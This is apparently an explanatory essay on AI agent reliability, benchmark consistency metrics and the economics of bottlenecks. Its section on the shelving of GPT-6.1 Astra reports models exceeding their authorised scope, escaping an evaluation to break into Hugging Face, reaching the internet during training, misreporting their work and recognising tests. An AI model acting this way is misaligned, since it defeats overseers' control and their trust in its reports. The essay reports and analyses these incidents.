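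The metric is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in all five runs scores 1. If it solves the task in four runs out of five, then $\hat p_t=0.8$ and the score is $0.6^2=0.36$, so a single failure lowers the score by almost two thirds. Three successes out of five score only 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore has a consistency of 1, while an agent that solves every task in three runs out of five has a consistency of 0.04, even though both are right 60% of the time. The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this metric.

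Using only five runs makes agents look a little more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with even odds on every task, would average 0.2 instead of zero.

### What the study found

Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The group suggests that consistent behaviour may be easier on τ-bench because its tasks are more structured, but they don't rule out other explanations.

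Even this small gain may partly reflect higher accuracy. Predictability makes up a third of the overall score, where the group measures it as one minus the Brier score. An agent that always reports 100% confidence scores 0.6 on this measure if it is right 60% of the time and 0.95 if it is right 95% of the time, even though it is no better at predicting its failures.

Progress varied widely across the separate dimensions. Calibration improved noticeably, particularly in Claude models. Recent models also broke the rules much less often, and the most capable model from each company did best. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Still, Arachne Mag's essayist notes that in the study's detailed results, GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. The test had only 26 airline tasks,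 so those percentages probably depend on a handful of cases, but few companies would let an employee with that record handle refunds.

Broken tools and altered data formats hurt most models' performance only a little. Rewording a request hurt it more, though the size of the effect varied a lot between models. This is odd, because an agent that can work around a failed tool should be able to handle a request with the same meaning and a few typos.

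Consistency remained low in every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same GAIA task. Larger models had better calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more.

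Another possible explanation is that the formula gives an agent full marks for consistency on a task it always fails. Suppose a small model solves two tasks out of ten every time and never solves the other eight. Its accuracy is 20% and its consistency is 1. A larger model solves those two and two others every time, solves four more in four runs out of five, and never solves the last two. Its accuracy is 72% and its consistency is 0.74. The larger model is at least as good on every task, but its consistency is lower because it usually solves four tasks that the small model always fails.

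So low consistency scores don't by themselves show that more capable models are harder to depend on. A better test would be whether newer models always solve the tasks that an older model solved only sometimes. The scores do show that, after years of rising accuracy, agents still get many tasks right on some runs and wrong on others. A person has to check the answers to all of these tasks unless the agent can tell which of its answers are wrong. Discrimination, the metric for this ability, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it is worse in some of the latest models.

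The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group used only one scaffold for each. They plan to try Claude Code and Codex, which programmers actually use and which could produce quite different results. The language model that judged violations makes mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The tests limited each task to five or ten minutes, so they provide no evidence about work that lasts hours. The newest model tested came out before GPT-6 Astra.

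### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

A model that is always right is also consistent, and if it always claims to be certain, it is perfectly calibrated. One might conclude that reliability will come with capability and needs no separate attention.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect model in an appendix, but consider it almost irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. It matters whether an imperfect agent fails on the same tasks each time, because only then can its developers find the cause and a firm deploy it safely with guardrails. A model can also do well on a benchmark's original wording but much worse when someone rephrases the questions.

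This is a good argument for measuring reliability separately, but a less convincing one that more capable models won't become reliable where firms need them to be. Benchmarks get harder every year, but an insurer's ordinary claims mostly don't. If a model's success rate on each of those claims rose from 90% to 99.9%, its consistency would rise from 0.64 to 0.996 because of the gain in accuracy alone. The disagreement is about whether general improvements in models will produce that kind of gain on ordinary jobs, or whether each job will need separate work to achieve it.

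Benchmarks that repeat each task can help show whether a model is inconsistent or unable to do the task. The Arachne Mag essay lists ten recent benchmarks as evidence of unreliability, but only three come with pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k tries. The others mostly give a single success rate, which can be low even if the model is consistent. Claude Fable 5 completes 3% of the long office projects in the AA-Briefcase benchmark, most likely because it can't do most of them.

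Two of the three benchmarks with pass^k suggest different problems. On TaxBench, which uses tax questions from real clients, GPT-5.5 Pro gets about 78% right on one try and about 29% right on all five tries. Since $0.78^5$ is 0.29, the result matches a model with the same 78% chance on every question, which is as inconsistent as a model with that accuracy can be. (The match would be just as exact if someone had calculated the 29% from the 78%.) On τ-bench Banking, which tests customer support, GPT-5.5 scores about 37% on one try and 21% on all four. Equal chances on every task would give about 2%, so its successes are concentrated on particular tasks. More capability could therefore help a lot in banking support, while tax clients would gain more from greater consistency.

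Sometimes a missing ability looks like unreliability to the user, who sees only that the same agent wrote a good program yesterday and a useless one today. Human-in-Loop-Bench tests models on programming and database tasks with necessary information removed, and lets them ask a simulated user for it. When the benchmark came out, models solved 75–89% of tasks within three tries if they had all the information, and 4–24% if they had to notice the gap and ask. Three tries rarely helped, so by the definitions used here most of these models lacked the ability to notice missing information and ask for it.

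The newest figure for consistency comes from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI reported that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If its mistakes were random and spread evenly across the questions, it would be a capable but unreliable analyst that succeeds on about 91% of single attempts. If it always failed the same questions, it would be fully dependable on the rest but unable to answer three in eight, and its single-attempt rate would be 62.5%.

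The Arachne Mag essayist expects unreliability to last. Steady gains in capability have needed exponentially more computing power, and a shortage of money or electricity may end that growth. The essayist admits that nobody can defend this forecast with much confidence, because researchers have barely begun to measure how reliability changes as models grow. The Princeton results give some reason to doubt the forecast. Calibration and compliance with rules improved noticeably within two years. The Princeton group takes this as a sign that AI companies had trained for them, but couldn't confirm it. If so, consistency might also improve once companies work on it directly.

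### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A model's behavior can also stop a company from releasing it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. These faults affected its intended use, because OpenAI had designed it to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

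According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to stopping before it had finished, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

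Jain's remark is a problem for the idea that agents automatically become more reliable as they become more capable. An agent needs persistence to finish a long job, but that persistence can also lead it to exceed a limit the user has set. A company that trains an agent to be more persistent may make it more capable but less safe to leave unsupervised.

Earlier in the same month, OpenAI had reported the opposite pattern. It based a test on a July incident in which its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release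 over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that a target relies on. The tests rank the two models in opposite orders, so neither reliably predicts how a model will behave elsewhere.

Misconduct also slowed the development of new models. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, in training and supposedly offline, found a flaw in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*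 (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, and described the new model as its most capable for complex professional projects. Unreliability therefore looks like a modest limit on releases, at least when a company is willing to fix the worst faults and accept others. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on some of the faults that remained. The report rates the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. The omissions are a problem even for people who use it only as an assistant, because a reviewer who relies on the model's account of its work won't know where to look for the mistake.

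## The view that the slowest remaining step sets the pace

If OpenAI had fixed all of these faults and the invoice firm's agent always got the export right, the developer would have the program in 20 minutes. Customers would still wait for the following week's release unless the firm also changed how it reviews and ships code. Many economists and some computer scientists think most work is like this. A better model speeds up one step, but the other steps take as long as before and soon account for nearly all of the time.

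Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton reliability study, made the best-known case for this view in a 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread the way electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. They predict that its effects will be profound but "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

### From a model to a changed workplace

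Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate them with programming. Invention produces a capability, such as the language model. Innovation turns the capability into a product, such as a code editor with a model inside. In early adoption, individuals learn what the product is good for and build simple apps with it. In adaptation, the last stage, organisations, markets and laws change to suit the technology.

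The stages move at different speeds. An AI company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, a step Narayanan and Kapoor call deployment. They use diffusion to mean how many people then use the model, for how long and for what. They think people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while it is much less certain that institutions will reform at all. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of the delay are obvious.

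For evidence of the gap, they point to ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released the first of these, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to think. A change to the product brought an existing ability into use. But the example also shows that a single release can remove a barrier to diffusion if that barrier is under the developer's control.

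Their figures on doctors are harder to interpret. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but many used it for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Doctors may have been slow to change their habits, or they may have had good reason to hold back, since the chatbots of 2024 made many more mistakes than current ones.

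A survey that Epoch AI cites has a similar ambiguity. Of the respondents who had never intentionally used AI at work, 58% said the tools weren't helpful, required or used in their jobs. Only 14% said they didn't understand the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them. The most common answer could mean that the tools lack a needed ability or that employers haven't changed anything yet, because the survey grouped "not helpful" with "not required".

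Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI tends to speed up the wrong steps. Earlier technology already made the easy parts of most office work quick, and the parts that are still slow are often held up by regulation or something else outside the firm. In law and scientific research, competition can also use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many filings, each law firm has become more productive, but the dispute takes at least as long to settle.

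One reply to this view, which assumes that the steps stay as they are, is that firms will redesign their work around AI. Narayanan's own favourite analogy, the electrification of factories, supports this reply. A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

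That took decades, partly because it required new buildings. The invoice firm could stop requiring a manager's approval for small changes almost immediately, but a hospital might have to persuade a regulator, an insurer and its own doctors before dropping a similar check. The argument from electrification is therefore strong for hospitals and much weaker for small software firms. A single estimate of how fast the economy adapts would hide this difference.

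### Whether models have to learn from real use

The outside world might also limit how fast AI itself improves. Cotra and Narayanan discussed this possibility in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. Narayanan thinks an agent will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. That takes time, because the cases have to occur first, and people may not want an agent to practise on them.

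The Second Thoughts post *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the resulting loop with two examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess better than any human in three hours of training because it could play against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars had been in development for about 20 years when the post appeared, and they still weren't available for trips on freeways or in snow. Waymo has to test each version on roads before it knows what to fix in the next one.

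Cotra replied that models might learn general skills from games, code and simulations, where practice is easy to get, and then need only a little data from the job itself. In her illustration, a model that had made 10 million attempts at various video games might need 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. If she is right about the size of the reduction, the need for real-world experience would mostly stop limiting the pace, because a large law firm may well have 10,000 old cases on file. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer would be strong evidence against his view.

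He added that the cost of errors also matters, along with the difficulty of collecting data. He had found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, more useful than agents that shop online, whose mistakes cost money.

Cotra also suspected that agents would become reliable once models reached human level at one or two abilities, mainly noticing their own errors and learning from few examples. Narayanan accepted that this could happen quickly in principle, but thought it would more likely take a long time.

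Unusually for this dispute, he said what would change his mind. One example was an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it checked everything three times and was far too slow and expensive to sell. Another was a general personal assistant, in 2025 or 2026, that booked flights and sent emails well enough for him to want to use it. He listed unreliability, missing context, cost and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent) among the barriers. He would significantly revise his view if developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application.

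Coding agents have come closest, and Karpathy's change of habits in late 2025 falls well within Narayanan's period. But the speed-limit argument predicts the least delay in coding, because code is so easy to check. It would be much better evidence for Cotra's view if an agent learned, mostly in a lab, to interview a client and draft an effective legal complaint, which is another of Narayanan's examples.

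Cotra pointed out that she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. Replacing every job takes as long as the most cautious hospital or court takes to adopt AI. She cared more about where the first explosive effects would appear. She worried that AI companies would use their models mainly to speed up their own research, where few outsiders can slow them down, though limited computing power and the time experiments take might. Narayanan said that seeing AI companies let their models lead teams and move significant money would substantially change his views on how suddenly the rest of the world might feel the effects.

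### Tasks that come in bundles

Epoch AI published an essay in 2025 about a puzzle in METR's results. Models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about an hour, yet people still write their own emails, most of which take much less time. The essay gives three reasons. First, time horizons differ enormously between fields, and the same method applied to chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Second, most work needs a success rate well above 50%. Third, real tasks come bundled with other tasks and with knowledge that the model doesn't have.

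He goes through emails he had received. One was about a possible job and proposed a chat. A model could write a polite answer in seconds, but it had no information about whether he was interested or when he was free. Another followed up on a conversation about a project, and the model had no record of that conversation. It would be easy to give a model access to his calendar, but giving it his conversations would mean recording them, which raises security and privacy problems, and many people would object.

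Suppose a reply takes ten minutes, eight to decide what to say and two to type it. A model that does the typing saves at most two minutes, however well it writes. The METR figures in the essay are long out of date, but longer time horizons don't change this calculation, because the eight minutes don't depend on how hard a problem the model can solve.

A more capable model could still collect some of the context by reading old messages or asking good questions. Amodei likewise denied that the context was out of reach in the case of Patel's video editor. This reply works for a project whose history is in the mailbox, but not for the job offer, because the writer needs time to decide whether he wants the job, and asking him won't make the decision any faster.

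The mix of tasks in a job also changes as models improve. In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan described jobs as bundles of tasks, and companies as even larger bundles. When AI takes over some of the tasks, the job soon consists of what AI can't yet do. Cotra gave a similar example from the writer Steve Newman, who had proposed measuring progress by the share of open issues that AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can solve one type of issue, people will use it for every issue of that type, and the issues still open will be the ones it can't solve. So a survey that asks how much of people's current work AI can do might give a low figure every year, even as AI does more.

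### Amdahl's law

How much a faster step is worth depends on how much time the other steps take. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Let a job take one unit of time, and let a model speed up a share $f$ of it by a factor of $s$. The rest still takes $1-f$, and the faster part now takes $f/s$, so the speed-up of the whole job is

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

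| Share of the time sped up ($f$) | $s=2$ | $s=10$ | $s=100$ | $s$ unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If a model does 80% of a job ten times as fast as a person, and a person does the rest, the whole job gets done 3.6 times as fast. Making the model another ten times faster raises this to 4.8. If the model instead does 90% of the job at its original speed, the figure rises to 5.3, which is more than any speed could achieve at 80%.

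Greater intelligence can raise either $s$ or $f$. If a new model writes the same code in less time, $s$ goes up, but the firm finishes the work hardly any sooner. If it can also do the review, or find out from the customer what the export is for, $f$ goes up. To use Amdahl's law to tell whether more intelligence will help, one has to know whether it lets the model take on steps that people still do.

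Making a model faster sometimes helps more than extending it to more of the job. If a model doubles the speed of 80% of a job, the whole job goes 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the model's speed again raises that to 2.5, while extending it to 90% of the job raises it only to 1.8. Coverage matters most once the model is already much faster than a person at the steps it does, as is usual for agents that finish in minutes what takes a developer days.

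Waiting time limits the speed-up for the invoice program. Suppose a developer would have needed three working days to write it, and review, approval and the wait for a release take another six. An agent that writes it in 20 minutes cuts the total from nine days to six days and 20 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. An agent ten times as fast would save another 18 minutes. If the firm cut the six days to two by releasing its software more often, the speed-up would be 4.4 times with the same model.

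But the developer is free for most of those three days and can start another piece of work. Amdahl's law measures only how much sooner one fixed task gets done.

John Gustafson, a computer scientist, made this objection in 1988. He had noticed that people with faster computers didn't run the same problem in less time. They ran a bigger problem in the same time. Gustafson's law therefore measures the shares after the speed-up instead of before it. If a share $g$ of the new working time goes to the part that runs $s$ times as fast, the same work would once have taken

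$$(1-g)+gs$$

times as long. With $g=0.8$ and $s=10$ this is 8.2, compared with Amdahl's 3.6 for what look like the same numbers.

Both calculations are correct. In Amdahl's version, the slow part takes 20% of the old time and 71% of the new, shorter time. In Gustafson's, it stays at 20% of the new time because people do ten times as much of the fast part. Gustafson denies that the amount of work is fixed, but his result also assumes that the slow part doesn't grow with the rest. This assumption was reasonable for his simulations, since a program takes about as long to start whether the problem is large or small, but it is doubtful for software that someone has to review, because ten times as much code needs roughly ten times as much reading.

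Gustafson's law therefore fits some uses of agents much better than others. Karpathy's dashboards and single-use apps need little review, and he can make as many as he likes. A bank can't skip review when it changes its payment system, so writing more changes would only lengthen the review queue. If the extra work is worth less than the old, as Karpathy's probably is, doing eight times as much brings less than eight times the benefit.

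### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have a version of Amdahl's law that measures output instead of time. Michael Kremer published a well-known form in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product requires several tasks, each done with some quality between 0 and 1, and the product's value depends on all the qualities multiplied together. Doing one task at quality 0.5 instead of 1 halves the value, however well the others are done.

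Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, improving one task also adds more value when the others are done better. With ten tasks, nine of them at quality 0.9, raising the last from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.19 to the value. If machines do the other nine perfectly, the same improvement adds 0.5. So the work of people who still do the last task can become more valuable as AI improves at the others.

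Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb build on this in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, and when a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Someone who spends two hours on each of four tasks can spend four hours on each of two once a machine does the others. The people and hours at the slow step are therefore not fixed in their model. The invoice firm could apply this immediately by having its developers review code in the time they used to spend writing it. Extra people or hours help much less when the slow step is a wait, such as a two-year drug trial, which ten more doctors couldn't finish in one year.

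Kremer's model leaves out the possibility that more of one task partly makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. At zero, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. At one or above, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. For two equally important tasks with outputs $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, a standard formula for total output is

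$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12 Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma=0.5$, both exponents become $-1$, and the formula simplifies to

$$Y=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2Y_1}+\frac{1}{2Y_2}}$$

If both tasks start with an output of 1, the total is 1. Raising $Y_1$ to 10 gives a total of 1.8. As $Y_1$ grows without limit, its term approaches zero and the total approaches 2, only double its starting value. These numbers match the first row of the table above because, at $\sigma=0.5$, the formula is Amdahl's law with each task's weight in place of its share of the time.

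Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this to the American economy. They call a task a *weak link* if production can't do without it. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share $v$ of national income, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-v}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Infinite productivity at everything software does now would therefore raise GDP by about 2% if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3, the value the two economists prefer. They put all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, at a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise output by 18% if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would multiply output by 3.4 if it is 0.75.

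Much therefore depends on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that $\sigma$ must be lower than these estimates, which include firms' freedom to switch a task from people to machines. They also note that a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became cheaper. This supports a value below one, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.75.

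The 18% gain also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing after its infinite automation. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the output of those tasks would roughly double, because cognitive work makes up half of what employers pay for labour. The gain would then be 48%. This is optimistic, since an accountant would need time to become a good electrician. But it shows that how well people can change jobs may matter more than whether the machines are excellent or infinitely good.

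The economists find that most of the historical benefit from improving machines came from using them for more tasks, rather than from speeding up tasks that were already automated. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had improved as fast as they really did, but only on the tasks they already did in 1950, the economists estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have been lost.

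The 87% estimate is shaky, and it falls to 57% with $\sigma=0.1$. The shares of automated tasks come from ChatGPT's Deep Research, which the two economists used instead of a team of research assistants, and they call this measurement "heroic". If tasks passed to machines at only half the rate ChatGPT estimated, the minimum by which machines improved faster than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The size of the result therefore depends on ChatGPT's account of economic history, but its direction is plausible on other grounds, since a 1950 economy with excellent looms and no computers would be poor by present standards.

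Weak links slow down only those who need the whole chain to work. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that they may speed up the risks of AI, because damage to one link can do great harm. Someone who uses a model to break into the financial system has to succeed at only one point and doesn't need the rest of the economy to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A more capable model may therefore help criminals straight away, even if the slowest step limits almost everyone else.

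### When AI takes over the slow step

The most direct objection to this view is that AI will learn to do the remaining steps too. Anand S (2026), in *How AI bottlenecks shift*, lists how his complaints about AI in coding changed. At first it couldn't write useful code, then it didn't know the project, and then it couldn't deliver a fix on its own. Now it delivers fixes faster than people can review or trust them. The list is one practitioner's impression, but the first three complaints were about things models couldn't do, and better models and tools resolved each of them within a few years.

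Removing the slowest step can have a sudden effect. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, uses the historian Thomas Hughes's term *reverse salient* for a single problem that holds back a whole system. AI may be very good at nine parts of a workflow and still be unable to automate it because it fails at the tenth. When someone solves that problem, AI's ability at the other nine comes into use at once.

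In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas make machines better, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more ideas. Growth speeds up in every case they consider, but slowly at first, because most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. With $\sigma=0.3$, infinite productivity at half of all tasks raises output by about 35%. Increasing that share from 95% to 99% of tasks doubles output, from 3.6 to 7.2 times its original level.

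They ran the simulations with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines go on improving as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income presumably means that the model has stopped being a useful description by then.)

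Critics of these results mostly dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered. It argues that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, examines the assumptions that keep growth slow in the model. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them up. The human workforce grows slowly, but AI that can do a worker's job amounts to extra workers, and a company can add those as fast as it can pay for computing power. People and machines also never share a task in the model, so a better machine can't make a person faster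 at a task that still needs a person. In practice, AI speeds up a code reviewer's work by finding the risky lines in a program.

Coey also doubts that data from the past 40 years or more can show how fast ideas will arrive once AI helps to produce them. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, and he offers no growth figures. His point about incentives seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on how good AI models eventually become. Labs already put most of their effort where customers will pay for it, and customers should pay most for help with whatever slows them down.

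Whether AI can take over a step also depends on why people still do it. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. People still do the rewiring because robots aren't good enough, which better AI might change, but they play professional sport because spectators want to watch people. The invoice firm's manager may approve each release because the agent sometimes gets the tax column wrong, in which case a better model can make her approval unnecessary. But if the firm's auditors require a person's signature, she will go on signing however good the model gets.

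## How errors build up over long tasks

An agent could shorten the invoice firm's wait by reviewing and releasing the program as well as writing it. But it would then have to get many more steps right in a row without anyone checking its work in between, so how much of the surrounding work it can take over depends on how quickly its chance of success falls as a job gets longer.

In the simplest model, a job has $n$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the job. The agent then succeeds with probability

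$$p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time.

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, set $p^n$ equal to one half and take logarithms:

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}\approx\frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

Here $1-p$ is the *step error rate*, the chance that one step goes wrong. The approximation works because $-\ln p$ is almost equal to $1-p$ when errors are rare. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 690 steps, so cutting the step error rate tenfold lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same odds.

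### One formula, two arguments

Pessimists conclude from this formula that an agent with any step error rate above zero will fail if the task is long enough. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from similar assumptions and reaches an optimistic conclusion. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can do jobs ten times as long. Progress seems to be running out on single-step benchmarks because the same improvement adds less than one point to the score. If an agent's value depends on the length of the jobs it can finish, spending more on better models may still be worthwhile when scores on short benchmarks have almost stopped rising.

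Karpathy's march of nines also looks less discouraging in this light. If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, each one multiplies the length of job an agent can complete at a given success rate by ten. But this rule applies to reliability per step, and a firm needs the whole job to be reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can take only ten steps before its chance of an error-free run falls to 99%.

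An agent that can do every step of a long task can still fail because of one random slip, and a benchmark of such tasks would then score it as less capable.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

The error rate per step may change during a job. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

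Most of the models tested, which came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The models may have become less accurate because the conversation grew longer with every turn, or because it contained their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but larger models lost less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the large models.

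The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, because after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. Asking the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the old turns from the conversation reduced it.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that labs train such models to succeed at tasks instead of just continuing text. Another is that the models' earlier reasoning isn't kept in the conversation, so they work out each turn from scratch.

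Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could not get past six. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were equally likely at every step, these figures would mean about one mistake in 1,900 steps for Claude and one in 10,000 for GPT-5. A test of single steps would need many thousands of questions to tell the two apart.

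Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than an office job, and any spreadsheet can do it without mistakes. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their results are from 2025, and models may have improved a lot since. Still, the experiment shows that a model can fail a long task even when it has the knowledge, plan and ability that the task requires.

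### A constant chance of failure

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, and METR measures their length in human time. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adapted the formula to fit. He assumed a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent which has made no fatal mistake so far has the same chance of making one in every further minute of the task. (The minutes are those a person would need.) For an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

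$$p(t)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{t/h}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Ord found that it fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve METR uses, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days.

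A firm that needs a high success rate has to give the agent much shorter tasks. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The horizons METR measured were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. That wait is about six doublings, so it would fall to about two years if horizons doubled every four months.

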